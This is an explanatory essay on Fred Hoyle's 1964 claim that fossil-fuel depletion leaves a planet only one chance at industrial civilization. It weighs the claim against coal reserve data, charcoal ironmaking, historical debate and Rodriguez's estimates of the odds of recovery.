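# Hoyle's one-shot argument: fossil fuels and recovery from the collapse of civilization

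## What Hoyle claimed in 1964, and how his forecast of depletion has held up

The one-shot argument is that a planet gets only one industrial civilization, because the first uses up the coal, oil and rich metal ores that any later one would need. It was made in 1964 by Fred Hoyle (1915–2001), a British astronomer known for his work on how stars make the chemical elements and for coining the phrase "Big Bang". The argument matters to people who study global catastrophes because, if Hoyle was right, a disaster that wrecked industry but spared most of humanity could still end high technology for good.

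In this debate, a collapse is a large and lasting loss of industry, institutions and technical capacity that leaves some people alive. Recovery means regaining roughly the technology that people had before the collapse. Re-industrialization is the step in recovery that leads from farming and handicraft to powered industry. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) instead call a collapse irreversible only if humanity permanently loses the capacity for a viable civilized future, and say that recovery need not reproduce today's technologies. A stable world of farmers and craftsmen might meet their standard, but it would not meet Hoyle's, which was about technology.

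### The passage

Hoyle makes the argument in a single paragraph of *Of Men and Galaxies* (1964), a 73-page collection of three popular lectures from the John Danz series at the University of Washington. Joel Franklin, a professor of applied science at Caltech who reviewed the book, wrote that the lectures cover the motives of scientists, an astronomer's view of life, and the future. He found Hoyle "sometimes superficial, sometimes profound". J. Gillis, writing in *Physics Today* in June 1965, enjoyed the more far-reaching topics as speculation on matters that could not yet be investigated. The paragraph on fuel is also speculative and contains no tonnages or dates.

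Hoyle argues that if humans fail on Earth, no other species will be able to take over, though he says people often claim that one will. His reason is that humans "have, or soon will have, exhausted" the physical prerequisites. "With coal gone, oil gone, high-grade metallic ores gone", no species, "however competent", could climb from primitive conditions to high-level technology. He calls this "a one-shot affair" and says the same is true of other planetary systems, each of which gets "one chance, and one chance only".

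Online copies of the passage differ slightly. In Today in Science History's *One-Shot Quotes*, Hoyle denies that another species would take over in the sense of "developing intelligence". Duncan (1996), *The Olduvai Theory*, by an engineer who heard the lectures, has "developing high intelligence". The extra word barely changes the meaning. The usual page reference, 61, comes from *One-Shot Quotes*, which gives it for both the 1964 edition and a 2005 reprint, but the reprint has 81 pages, so the number may not fit both. In either wording Hoyle conflates intelligence with technology. On his account an animal would need coal for industry, but nothing in the paragraph explains why it would need coal to become intelligent.

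Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Humans have used up the Earth's coal, oil and high-grade ores, or soon will.
2. The climb from primitive conditions to high technology requires those materials.
3. The requirement binds every species, whatever its abilities.
4. The same holds on other planets.
5. So each planetary system gets one chance at high technology.

Hoyle's conclusion depends mostly on the second step, which he asserts without defending. He also assumes, without saying so, that the deposits will not form again in time to help and that the first civilization will leave behind nothing that could replace them. Because he claims that recovery is impossible, a single workable route without fossil fuel would refute him. Showing only that recovery would be slow, unlikely or hard would neither refute his claim nor prove it.

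The argument is also conditional. Hoyle introduces the consequence with the words "If we fail", and he did not think that intelligent life normally fails. Franklin reports that in the same lectures he guessed that "a million or more" civilizations might be in contact across the galaxy, which is consistent with one chance per planet if many planets succeed.

Hoyle wrote only about a successor species, some animal that might evolve toolmaking long after humans had gone. Most later readers have applied his words to human survivors of a collapse, whose situation would be quite different. Survivors would inherit books, crops and livestock, and could salvage metal and machines in quantities no Bronze Age smith ever had. It would also help them to know that steam engines and electric motors are possible. A new species millions of years later would find little of this, although geology would have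 had time to expose fresh seams and ores. An argument against the prospects of one group may therefore fail for the other.

### Forerunners

Hoyle had warned of "an ultimately disastrous decline in world-wide resources" long before 1964, in a preface dated November 1952. At about the same time the physicist Charles Galton Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, published *The Next Million Years*, which Time's *Million-Year Prophecy* summed up as a forecast that the human future would be much like its deplorable past. Darwin treated coal and oil as capital that had built up over hundreds of millions of years and that people were spending in a few centuries. Afterwards, humanity would have to live on its yearly earnings of energy. He compared the change to that of a man who has lived for years on savings and "suddenly finds he has to earn" his money, in a passage reprinted in Duncan (2009), a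 later version of *The Olduvai Theory*.

Darwin estimated that, at the rates of use in his day, oil would last about a century and coal much less than five hundred years. He added that doubling or trebling these estimates would not affect his argument, since the difference was negligible on his time scale. Hoyle could make the same reply, which matters when interpreting the coal statistics.

The American geophysicist M. King Hubbert, whom Duncan quotes at length, had come closer to Hoyle's conclusion in *Science* in 1949. Hubbert described the burning of fossil fuel as a brief spike in human history, an irreversible release of energy that "can only happen once", and he called the events that went with it "intrinsically incapable of repetition". But he believed that people could keep energy use high indefinitely by turning to sunlight. If they fell back to farming instead, he thought the cause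 would be "cultural degeneration". He therefore supports Hoyle's first step, that fossil fuels can be used only once, but not the second, that nothing else could replace them.

Hoyle knew Darwin's views, having answered one of his magazine articles in *Forecasting the Future?* (1956). Darwin had predicted that population would always press against the food supply until starvation checked it. Hoyle agreed that growth had to stop, but not that hunger had to stop it. He pointed out that some songbirds limit their numbers by dividing up territory, and that Britain's birth rate had held steady for thirty years under no harsher pressure than the threat of a lower standard of living. He cited Darwin's article, his own, and Harrison Brown's *The Challenge of Man's Future* (1954) as a sign that people had begun to respond to the danger. The exchange was about food and population, not fuel, but it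 shows that eight years before the lectures Hoyle considered the problems grave but not insoluble. If the one-shot argument is right, failing to solve them would have more serious consequences.

### Duncan's forecast

Duncan turned Hoyle's conditional claim into a prediction with dates. He was in the audience in 1964 and found the idea "incredulous, bizarre, preposterous—and possibly inevitable". Twenty-five years later he returned to it with what became his Olduvai theory, named after the gorge in Tanzania known for its Stone Age tools. He predicted that the world's yearly energy use per person would rise and then fall, once, and he dated the industrial phase from 1930 to about 2025. He marked three points on his sketch of the centuries after 2100 with the note that "recurring future attempts at industrialization fail". Since humans would be making those attempts, this is an early case of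 a reader extending Hoyle's claim from other species to human survivors.

In 1996 the data seemed to support Duncan. Energy use per person had peaked in the late 1970s and, in his own series, had since fallen by about 0.6% a year. He invited readers to test the theory against data from the next few decades. Duncan (2005), in an updated *The Olduvai Theory*, forecast a "cliff" from about 2008, with electricity grids failing permanently, region by region. It also forecast that world population would peak at 6.9 billion in 2015 and fall to 2 billion by 2050. Duncan (2007), under the same title, put the start of the terminal decline between 2008 and 2012.

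By then the ratio had begun to climb again. Duncan acknowledged in 2009 that it had risen 9.7% between 2000 and 2007, and he attributed the rise to a few poorer countries, chiefly China, India and Brazil. He moved the world peak to about 2010 but still predicted that energy use per person would fall to its 1930 level by 2030, which he put at 3.53 barrels of oil equivalent (a unit that measures all fuels by the energy in a barrel of oil). His figures for rich and poor countries imply a world average of roughly 12 barrels in 2007, so he was predicting a fall of about 70%.

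Nothing like what Duncan forecast has happened, so his theory has failed the test he set for it. The Energy Institute, which took over the BP statistics he used, counted about 620 exajoules of primary energy in 2023. For some 8.1 billion people, that is the equivalent of a little over 13 barrels of oil each. The average would have to fall by almost three quarters between 2023 and 2030 to meet his forecast. Population passed 8 billion in 2022, by which time Duncan had expected it to be well into decline.

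Duncan's failed forecast reflects less on Hoyle than one might expect, because Duncan predicted that industrial civilization would decline from internal causes on a set schedule, and Hoyle had not. The failure doesn't test the idea Duncan took from Hoyle, that three attempts at a second industrial revolution would fail. It does weaken their shared assumption about timing, since China's growth, which did more than anything else to make Duncan's curve wrong, ran largely on coal.

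### How much coal is left, and for whom

The world mined about nine billion tonnes of coal in 2024. Annual coal use, measured by energy, has nearly tripled since the mid-1960s, when Hoyle thought exhaustion was near. BP's *Statistical Review of World Energy* put proved reserves at 1.07 trillion tonnes at the end of 2020, enough for 139 years at that year's reduced output. At the 2024 rate, those reserves would last about 120 years.

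Reserves are the deposits that companies can extract profitably with present technology. Resources include all deposits that geologists know or think exist, and for coal they are many times larger than reserves. The number of years of supply is reserves divided by current output, so it changes whenever either figure does. If output grew by 2% a year, a 120-year supply of coal would run out in about 62 years. If prices rose or machines improved, companies could reclassify some resources as reserves, and the number would go up.

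Hoyle's first step is therefore wrong about coal as a description of either 1964 or the 2020s. Darwin's reply can defend the "soon", since a century or two is short in the life of a species, but it makes the argument depend on when the collapse comes. If civilization fell in 2030, it would leave behind a trillion tonnes of coal, but by 2200 that coal might be gone. And if people give up coal before they have burned it all, the exhaustion that Hoyle foresaw may never happen.

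The better defence of Hoyle rests on how much fuel a society without modern machinery could reach and use, rather than on the total. People with picks and baskets can follow a seam into a hillside from where it surfaces, or sink a shallow pit. Pits below the water table flood and need pumps, and deeper workings also need forced air and hoists. In eighteenth-century Britain, early steam engines did much of this pumping and burned coal from the mines they drained, so shallow coal helped make deeper mining possible. A society that found the shallow coal gone would have to start with deeper coal, without steam engines to drain the mines.

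Miners everywhere took the easy seams first. Many of today's large surface mines reach coal by stripping away tens of metres of rock with diesel trucks and with excavators that can weigh thousands of tonnes. Britain, where coal-fired industry began, closed its last deep mine in 2015 with plenty of coal still in the ground. About three quarters of the world's reserves are in five countries (the United States, Russia, Australia, China and India), and a village in Italy or Kenya without railways or ships couldn't use coal from Wyoming.

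The same goes for oil. Duncan notes that producers in Chechnya were selling oil from wells dug by shovel before 1833; much of today's oil comes from under the sea or from thousands of metres down. Metals differ because using them does not destroy them. Copper miners now mine rock that is well under 1% metal, which no primitive smelter could handle, but much of the copper already extracted sits in wires and pipes. Hoyle (1977), speaking at *Nobel Conference XII The Nature of the Physical Universe*, said that the cheapest metals, such as magnesium and aluminium, are also among the most abundant in the cosmos. Of the three losses on Hoyle's 1964 list, the fuels are the ones survivors could not replace by scavenging in ruins.

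The first step of Hoyle's argument is much more plausible if it refers only to accessible deposits, and it could then be true today even with a trillion tonnes of coal still in the ground. Reserve tables cannot settle whether it is, because they include deep coal that only heavy machinery can reach and leave out thin seams near the surface that no company would mine but a village with shovels might.

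## Could industry be rebuilt without coal? The engineering case from 2014 onward

Lewis Dartnell, a British astrobiologist, wrote the best-known engineering treatment of Hoyle's second step, the claim that reaching high technology requires coal, oil and rich ores. His book *The Knowledge* (2014) is a popular manual for survivors rebuilding from scratch. In a 2015 essay in the magazine Aeon, *Out of the Ashes*, he asked whether they could do it without fossil fuels. His answer, reprinted in Gizmodo's *Could Post-Apocalyptic Humans Reboot Civilization Without Fossil Fuels?*, was "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult".

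In his essay, Dartnell granted Hoyle's first step, that the coal would be gone, in order to test the second. He imagined that the collapse came a century or two from now, or that the survivors lived too far from an open pit. This is a harder case than survivors would face today. Dartnell told the careers charity 80,000 Hours in a 2022 interview that plenty of coal still lies near enough to the surface for open-cast mining, though oil would be much harder to get.

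Industry uses fossil fuels to drive machines, produce high temperatures, remove oxygen from iron ore, and supply raw material for chemicals. A substitute that works for one of these purposes may be useless for another.

### Driving machines

Machines are the easiest part, since the first factories ran without coal. Technics History's *The Steam Revolution* (2021) describes the cotton mill that Richard Arkwright and his partners opened at Cromford, in the English Midlands, in 1772. A waterwheel drove the spinning machines, and two hundred people tended them day and night in two shifts. Wind power also stayed in use for a long time. The number of windmills crushing oilseeds around Lille, in northern France, peaked only in the 1840s, according to a book review in La Vie des idées.

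A waterwheel can directly drive only nearby machinery, but a generator and wire can carry its power farther. In a passage in Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* (2015), Dartnell imagines a society that connects generators to simple windmills and waterwheels, later builds turbines and dams, and relies mainly on electric trains and trams for transport. Steam power need not come first, because a generator is mostly magnets and copper wire, and a medieval millwright who knew the principle could have built a crude one.

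Solar panels are less promising because they would be hard to replace. Lall (2015), in *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?*, quotes Dartnell's estimate that a panel's output falls by about 1% a year. At that rate, an inherited panel would still give 60% of its original power after fifty years if the wiring and seals lasted, so the first generations would benefit. But new panels need silicon almost as pure as a computer chip's, and Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that he couldn't convince himself a society could leap straight to making it.

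Road vehicles could run on wood gas. Wood that smoulders with too little air to burn fully gives off carbon monoxide and hydrogen, which a modified petrol engine can burn. The gas gives less power than petrol and the equipment is bulky and dirty, but drivers in Europe ran hundreds of thousands of cars and lorries on it during the fuel shortages of the Second World War.

### Heat and carbon

High temperatures are harder to get without fossil fuel. Mirrors are easy to make and can focus enough sunlight to boil water and turn a turbine, but they need a sunny climate, and Dartnell doubts that they could readily heat the inside of a blast furnace. He writes that there are "few good options but to burn stuff" for reaching white heat.

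Dartnell's own book suggests that this is too gloomy about electricity. *Everything You Need to Know to Rebuild Civilization from Scratch*, an excerpt from its metals chapter, recommends melting scrap steel in arc furnaces that run on renewable power. An electric arc reaches about 6,000°C, far hotter than steelmaking requires.

Melting ore, though, does not turn it into iron. The ore is mostly iron oxide, and a smelter has to remove the oxygen. In a blast furnace, burning carbon produces carbon monoxide, which does this:

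Fe₂O₃ + 3CO → 2Fe + 3CO₂

Reducing iron ore takes three atoms of carbon for every two of iron, or 0.32 tonnes of carbon per tonne of iron. Real furnaces use more because they also burn carbon for heat. If electricity supplies the heat, carbon use falls towards the chemical minimum. Swedish engineers showed this at Trollhättan from 1910 by smelting ore with hydroelectric power and charcoal.

Charcoal can also fully replace coal in smelting iron, and ironmasters everywhere relied on it before coke (coal baked to drive off its impurities). Brazil still uses it on an industrial scale. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Sustainable charcoal* estimated that 30% of the country's pig iron, the crude metal from a blast furnace, was made with charcoal, compared with less than 1% worldwide. That estimate is more than a decade old, but the industry remains large. Global Forest Coalition (2020), a campaign group critical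 of the industry, reports that Brazil produced 5.2 million tonnes of charcoal in 2017.

Much of the equipment is simple. *Charcoal Production in Brazil* calls the technology archaic and says most kilns have no machinery. The most common type is a brick dome, according to *Improvements Of Brazilian Carbonization Industry* (Pelaez-Samaniego, Garcia-Perez and colleagues, 2008). The blast furnaces can be small too. A study for UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, found that cheap charcoal let small Brazilian works make high-grade pig iron for much less than it cost in rich countries. Charcoal crumbles under loads that coke can bear, so charcoal furnaces can't be as tall. That limit would hardly trouble a town of survivors, though it is a drawback for a modern steel company.

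Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that Brazilians use their wood sustainably, which is only partly true. According to decades-old figures from FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, the steelmaker Acesita used about 480,000 tonnes of charcoal a year, only 250,000 tonnes of it from plantations. A later FAO study estimated that the ironworks of Carajás, in the Amazon, needed 12 million cubic metres of wood each year, which meant clearing about 200,000 hectares of forest. Clearing yields those 60 cubic metres per hectare only once, whereas a good eucalyptus plantation grows as much in under two years and can be harvested repeatedly.

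### The land needed for a million tonnes of iron

The land needed to supply charcoal for ironmaking depends on how much charcoal a tonne of iron requires, how much wood a tonne of charcoal requires, and how much wood a hectare grows each year.

A well-run charcoal furnace uses about 0.7 tonnes of charcoal per tonne of pig iron. A good kiln turns roughly 30% of the dry weight of wood into charcoal, so a tonne of charcoal takes about 3.3 tonnes of wood, or 6.7 cubic metres of eucalyptus. Tridge's *Brazil sets record in planted forests* (2025), citing the Brazilian tree industry's annual report, puts average growth at 35.7 cubic metres per hectare a year. Making a million tonnes of iron a year would need 700,000 tonnes of charcoal, 4.7 million cubic metres of wood and about 130,000 hectares of plantation, a square 36 kilometres on a side.

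Figures from a working estate are less favorable. According to a company report reposted as Belegger.nl's *Vallourec Florestal Producing 260KT Charcoal for BF*, the tube maker Vallourec produces 260,000 tonnes of charcoal a year in Brazil from an estate of 164,400 hectares, about half of which is covered by native trees. If all the wood comes from the other half, each planted hectare yields 3.2 tonnes of charcoal a year, and the million tonnes of iron would require about 220,000 hectares.

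Survivors in a cool climate would do much worse. Suppose they get five tonnes of dry wood per hectare a year from ordinary woodland, lose four fifths of its weight when they turn it into charcoal in earth-covered heaps, and burn two tonnes of charcoal for each tonne of iron. They would then need two million hectares, about 13% of England and Wales, to make a million tonnes of iron a year.

| | Brazilian averages | Vallourec's estate | Crude methods, cool climate |
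|---|---|---|---|
| Charcoal per tonne of iron | 0.7 t | 0.7 t | 2 t |
| Charcoal per hectare a year | 5.3 t | 3.2 t | 1 t |
| Land for 1 million t of iron a year | 130,000 ha | 220,000 ha | 2,000,000 ha |

A lack of coal would not, by itself, keep a society from making iron on a nineteenth-century scale. Britain made about 70,000 tonnes of pig iron in 1788 and a quarter of a million in 1806, and first reached a million tonnes a year in the mid-1830s. Smelting the 1806 output with charcoal, even by crude methods, would have taken half a million hectares of woodland, or about 3% of England and Wales. The charcoal Brazil made in 2017 could have smelted roughly seven million tonnes of iron if all of it had gone into furnaces, which is about what Britain made each year in the 1870s, at the height of its industrial lead.

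Brazil's mills alone made about 25 million tonnes of crude steel in the first nine months of 2025, according to Instituto Aço Brasil's *Estatísticas da Indústria do Aço* (2025), and the world now makes some 1.3 billion tonnes of pig iron a year. Replacing the coke used to make that pig iron with charcoal would take 170 to 290 million hectares of plantation at Brazilian yields, up to almost a fifth of the area of the world's cropland. A recovering population of a few hundred million would need far less iron.

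Iron was only one use of coal. People also burned it to heat homes, fire bricks, boil salt and raise steam, and using wood for all that would take far more land. According to Dartnell, a hectare of coppice (trees that resprout from the stump after each cutting) yields as much energy a year as five to ten tonnes of coal. His figure comes from the end of the Aeon essay, which the blog Subrealism reprinted as *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016), a title gloomier than his conclusion. At that yield, replacing the nine billion tonnes of coal the world now mines each year would take 0.9 to 1.8 billion hectares, roughly the area of the world's cropland.

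Wood competes with food for land, which is why Dartnell thinks an industrial revolution without coal would be "at a minimum, very difficult". He thinks one would be most likely in parts of Scandinavia or Canada, where fast rivers could supply electricity and large forests could supply heat. A collapse that killed most people would free farmland, and he told 80,000 Hours that forest would return to it within a decade or two. But as the new society grew, it would face the same shortage as sixteenth-century England, where wood near the towns became scarce and expensive. The wood supply would therefore limit how large a coal-free industrial society could grow more than whether one could start.

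### Chemicals

Oil and gas supply the carbon in most plastics, solvents and pesticides. Wood can supply some of the same compounds. Heating it without air, a process called pyrolysis, leaves charcoal and drives off vapours that condense into methanol, acetic acid and tar. Chemists got these compounds from wood before they turned to coal and oil. Pelaez-Samaniego and colleagues report that Brazil's brick kilns let the vapours escape, causing serious pollution. A rebuilt charcoal industry could collect them as raw material instead.

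Fertilizer can be made without natural gas, though most factories use it. From 1905, factories in Norway fixed nitrogen from the air with electric arcs powered by hydroelectricity, and later ones got their hydrogen by splitting water. Both methods use a great deal of electricity, which again favours places with fast rivers. Wood could replace oil in a small chemical industry, but not in today's volumes.

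### Metal from the ruins

Hoyle's third missing resource, high-grade ore, is the weakest part of his case if the survivors are human. The world has roughly thirty billion tonnes of steel in use, and one per cent of it would supply a million tonnes a year for three centuries. A smith can reforge a steel girder without smelting any ore.

Dartnell describes a machinist who in the 1980s built a whole metal workshop from little more than clay, sand, charcoal and scrap. He melted aluminium in a clay-lined bucket and cast the parts of a lathe, which he used to help finish the lathe itself and to make the other machines. Aluminium suits this work because it melts at a low temperature and resists corrosion. Dartnell adds that a long, accurate screw thread is so hard to cut from scratch that survivors should hope to find one.

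Steel lasts less well. In a temperate inland climate, bare steel loses very roughly 25 micrometres a year from each exposed face, so a centimetre-thick plate exposed on both sides would rust through in about two hundred years. Steel buried in sound concrete lasts longer, but survivors would have to break it out. Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that even badly corroded metal amounts to rich ore, and rust is around 60% iron or more, as good as what many mines sell. But a smith can reuse a girder with heat alone, whereas rust has to be smelted with charcoal in a furnace, like any other ore. Much of the rust will also have washed into the soil. Salvage therefore saves less fuel the longer recovery takes.

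Reuse wastes metal too. If people lost a tenth of their stock in each thirty-year generation, about 35% would remain after three centuries and 3% after a thousand years. Even 3% of today's steel is about 900 million tonnes, and iron ore is so common in the Earth's crust that it was never likely to run out. Copper is a greater concern because the remaining ores are poor and electrical machines need wire, but it corrodes slowly and aluminium can replace it in many uses.

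### Machines that need machines

A more serious difficulty is that industrial technologies depend on one another. For example, the machines that reach deep coal and oil were first built with fuel that was easier to reach. Slashdot's *Can Civilization Reboot Without Fossil Fuels?* calls this a chicken-and-egg problem in its summary of Dartnell's essay. The substitutes have the same problem. In a passage reprinted in Long Now's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch*, Dartnell points out that they "all presuppose" efficient steam turbines, power stations and internal combustion engines, and that survivors might no longer know how to build them.

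According to Long Now, the designer Thomas Thwaites tried to make an electric toaster from raw materials, smelting the ore himself, and the result worked for thirty seconds. A society would not start rebuilding with toasters, and Thwaites was one man working on one project, so his attempt is only a small illustration of how hard it would be to rebuild industry.

Britain's miners escaped such a circle with steam engines. Newcomen's engine, dated to 1712 in lecture slides from the University of Chicago, wasted almost all the energy in its fuel, but fuel cost next to nothing at a coal mine. Dartnell asks whether anyone could afford to experiment with such wasteful engines if all the fuel had to come from trees.

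A society that had lost all technical knowledge might well be unable to rebuild industry without coal. One that had kept some books could skip the wasteful early steam engines and go directly to a condensing engine or an electric pump powered by a waterwheel. Once charcoal iron and hydroelectricity had given it pumps and drills, it could reach coal that its ancestors could not have dug by hand. This deep coal could not start an industrial revolution, but it could well speed one up. Needing coal to reach coal is therefore a much greater obstacle for Hoyle's successor species, which would inherit neither books nor scrap, than for people.

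### Did Britain need coal the first time?

Only one industrial revolution has happened independently, and historians disagree about what coal contributed to it. E. A. Wrigley argued that any economy that depends on plants for food, fodder and fuel eventually runs out of land, and that coal freed Britain from this limit. He estimated that replacing the coal England and Wales burned in 1800 would have required woodland covering about a third of their land, and that by the 1850s it would have required one and a half times their total area. The historian Bret Devereaux makes a similar argument in ACOUP's *Why No Roman Industrial Revolution?* (2022), treating the shift from an "organic" to a "mineral" economy as a change in kind, comparable only to the invention of farming.

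Kenneth Pomeranz argued in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that Britain pulled ahead of the Yangzi delta, China's richest region, because Britain had coal close to its workshops and food and cotton from American land, while the delta had neither. Robert Allen's explanation is that British wages were high and coal was cheap, so a machine that burned coal to save labour was profitable in Britain when it would have lost money elsewhere.

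Gregory Clark and David Jacks concluded in 2007, from prices for coal and firewood and the rents that mine owners paid for their seams, that demand drove the growth in coal output more than better mining did, and that owning the coalfields added almost nothing to English incomes. They argued that wood from the Baltic could have replaced coal at a bearable cost. Joel Mokyr gives most of the credit for industrialization to the spread of useful knowledge, and thinks that coal helped but that inventive people could have managed without it.

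If Clark and Jacks or Mokyr are right, Hoyle's second step fails even for the first industrialization. Their case is weaker for a world without coal, because Britain could hardly import Baltic timber if the Baltic countries needed it for their own furnaces. It also concerns Britain up to the 1860s, before cheap steel and electricity.

If Wrigley is right, land limits a coal-free economy. The limit is severe for a crowded country but would be much looser for survivors with empty farmland and plantation trees that grow several times faster than English oak. Allen's argument that nobody would have had a reason to develop the steam engine without cheap coal explains why people invented the machines where they did. It supports Hoyle less than it may seem to, because survivors would be copying the machines, as later countries did in conditions that would never have produced them.

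The historian Warren Dean proposed that wood, rather than hydroelectricity, had powered the industrialization of São Paulo, Brazil. Brannstrom checked this against two sets of data that Dean had not used (*Was Brazilian Industrialisation Fuelled by Wood?*) and found that Dean was broadly right about the reliance on wood but had underestimated the use of coal, some of it imported. São Paulo's factories could also buy machinery from countries that ran on coal, so the case shows that wood can fuel factories on a large scale but doesn't show that a society can build them with wood alone.

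The physicist Tom Murphy draws a more pessimistic lesson from the same history. In Do the Math's *Shedding our Fossil Fuel Suit*, he notes that computers, lasers and solar cells all appeared after fossil fuels took hold, and thinks it much harder to argue that people would have comparable technology without them. He may be right about a first industrialization, when each invention had to be useful in its own right before anyone knew where it would lead. But the order of events in a single history cannot establish Hoyle's claim that coal was necessary. Dartnell concludes that the slow route, through renewable electricity and sustainably grown wood, "might be possible after all. Then again, it might not."

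## How likely is recovery, and is it worth saving coal for it? Estimates from 2019 to 2022

A milder version of Hoyle's argument entered the study of existential risks, which are threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called cases in which humanity survives but is permanently prevented from realizing that potential "crunches". The first cause he listed was resource depletion. If some other disaster destroyed today's technology, survivors might be unable to rebuild it because earlier generations had already used the most accessible coal, oil and minerals.

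Hoyle had said that recovery would be impossible, whereas Bostrom said only that it might be. Bostrom added that well-preserved information about past technology could make recovery easier. He thought crunches much less likely than sudden extinction and advised against giving them a dominant role, but he did not estimate their probability.

### Rodriguez's estimate

Luisa Rodriguez tried to estimate how likely recovery is in a study she drafted between October 2019 and April 2020, with funding from the Forethought Foundation and Dartnell as her supervisor. She published it in 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good, and warned readers that parts of it were probably substantially wrong. She assumed a severe collapse, in which the survivors' descendants lose industry and farming and live by hunting and gathering.

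Farming did not worry her much. People in several regions took it up independently soon after the climate settled at the end of the last ice age, so she expected survivors to return to it within years if the climate stayed stable. But industry has arisen only once, and that may have been luck. Song China had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machinery by the twelfth century, and its food output grew faster than its population, but growth stalled in the thirteenth. Scholars disagree about whether China lacked something essential or was just unlucky.

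A single case cannot settle how long farmers usually wait for an industrial revolution, so Rodriguez tried two assumptions. In both, the wait follows an exponential distribution, which means that the chance of industrializing in any given year stays the same however long people have waited already. If half of all re-run histories would have industrialized as soon as ours did, she put the average wait at 10,000 years, with a 90% range of 500 to 30,000. If only a tenth would have, the average is 90,000 years and the range 4,400 to 280,000. (The first set of figures is slightly off, because an average of 10,000 years puts the halfway point at about 7,000, but correcting it would change little.)

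Survivors would start in different conditions from the first farmers, and Rodriguez guessed how much each difference would speed them up or slow them down.

| What differs after a collapse | Lowest multiplier | Highest multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Natural resources and salvaged goods | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Books and other surviving knowledge | 1.1 | 2 |
| Population growth | 1.1 | 3 |
| Institutions, norms and values | 5 | 10 |
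| Possible aversion to technology | 0.9 | 1 |
| All five multiplied together | 2.7 | 90 |

She writes that she added the multipliers, but her overall range of 3 to 90 comes from multiplying them. Dividing the two average waits by this range gives 100 to 3,700 years in the better case and 1,000 to 33,000 in the worse.

Most of the speed-up comes from institutions and values. Rodriguez reasoned that these outlast tools, and that medieval Europe would have advanced much faster if it had understood the scientific method, but she called this part of the estimate very speculative. Without it, the speed-up factor would range from about 0.5 to 9, and at the low end survivors would take almost twice as long as the first farmers did.

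Her figure for books is more cautious and better supported. The world has 2.6 million libraries, about 80,000 of them in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. She also gives examples of people losing skills despite having models to copy. Islanders in Vanuatu forgot how to build seagoing canoes, and builders mostly forgot how to make concrete until 1824, even though the Pantheon still stood in Rome. She thinks books make such losses less likely now, though they are poor at teaching skills that people learn by practice.

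### The race against extinction

Rodriguez then asked whether recovery would come before some natural disaster, such as an asteroid impact, finished humanity off. Suppose that recovery takes τ years on average, that natural causes would end humanity at a rate of λ per year, and that both waits are exponential. The chance that recovery comes first is

P = ∫₀^∞ (1/τ)e^(−t/τ) · e^(−λt) dt = 1/(1 + λτ)

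The first part of the integral is the probability density of recovery at time t, and the second is the chance that people are still alive then. This formula reproduces the figures in her table if the longest waits are 3,300 and 30,000 years, which come from dividing by 3 instead of 2.7.

| Average wait for recovery | Extinction rate of 1 in 870,000 a year | Extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 a year |
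|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 99.99% | 99% |
| 1,000 years | 99.9% | 93% |
| 3,300 years | 99.6% | 81% |
| 10,000 years (no speed-up) | 99% | 58% |
| 30,000 years | 97% | 32% |
| 300,000 years (all of human history again) | 74% | 4.5% |

Her main estimate, a 97% to 99.99% chance of recovery, uses the lower extinction rate, which is based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived. The higher rate is based on the shorter record of *Homo sapiens*. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall calculated both in 2019 as upper limits, so the true risk could be well below either. From the record of *Homo sapiens* alone, they thought the rate was likely below 1 in 87,000, and at that rate even a 30,000-year wait leaves a 74% chance of recovery. The 32% is therefore a very pessimistic figure for that wait. But a few scattered bands in a damaged world might be easier to wipe out than the past populations on which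 these rates are based.

"Recovery" also has no single meaning here. Rodriguez writes of regaining current technology, but her estimated waits end at an industrial revolution. One reader took her to mean roughly the technology of 1945, when people first acquired the means to destroy themselves. Britain took less than two centuries to get from its first factories to that point, so the difference matters little when the waits are thousands of years, unless the later stages need fuel that the earlier ones did not.

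### Slow recovery and blocked recovery

Rodriguez's model cannot test Hoyle's claim, because it assumes that people always recover if they survive long enough. Depletion affects only the first multiplier, where she combines it with the benefits of salvage, and at worst it doubles the wait. At the lower extinction rate, people can expect to survive for hundreds of thousands of years, so doubling a wait of 30,000 years cuts the chance of recovery only from 97% to 94%. Even a wait ten times as long leaves the chance at 74%.

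It cannot afford to be stuck. Let q be the probability that something blocks the path altogether. The chance of recovery becomes

P = (1 − q)/(1 + λτ)

Hoyle holds that q = 1, which makes the chance of recovery zero whatever the other numbers are. Rodriguez assumes that q = 0 without examining the assumption, and her most optimistic estimate, 99.99%, depends on it. With q at 5%, that estimate falls to 95%, so the chance of failure rises more than four hundredfold. At the lower extinction rate, and with waits of a few thousand years or less, the chance of recovery is close to 1 − q.

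Dartnell's evidence on charcoal and water power suggests that q is well below 1, though it can't show that q is zero. Rodriguez listed unknown resource constraints among the reasons she might be wrong. She considered two materials missing from Hoyle's list, sulphur and phosphorus. Miners have taken most of the sulphur from easily reached volcanic deposits, but survivors could get it from pyrite, a common mineral, if they knew enough chemistry. She expected phosphorus for fertilizer to last for centuries at least, but a reader replied that today's miners are taking the easiest phosphate rock first, as they did with coal.

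Another reader described how scarcity could block recovery without making any single technology impossible. If fuel and ores cost too much, the economy might never grow faster than the population. If output grows by 1% a year and population by 0.5%, income per person doubles in about 140 years, leaving people more to spend on machines and schooling. But if expensive fuel holds output growth to 0.3%, income per person falls until more people die or fewer are born. Economists call this a Malthusian trap, and most farming societies before 1800 seem to have been in one.

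This is a better argument for Hoyle's conclusion than his own, because it holds even though charcoal can smelt iron. But it doesn't show that recovery is impossible. A collapse would leave survivors with plenty of land per person for several generations, and what they learned from books on crop rotation and germs would raise output with little fuel. People might also have fewer children before hunger forced them to, as Hoyle had argued against Darwin in 1956. The trap would also have to hold everywhere, since one region that escaped it could supply machines to the rest.

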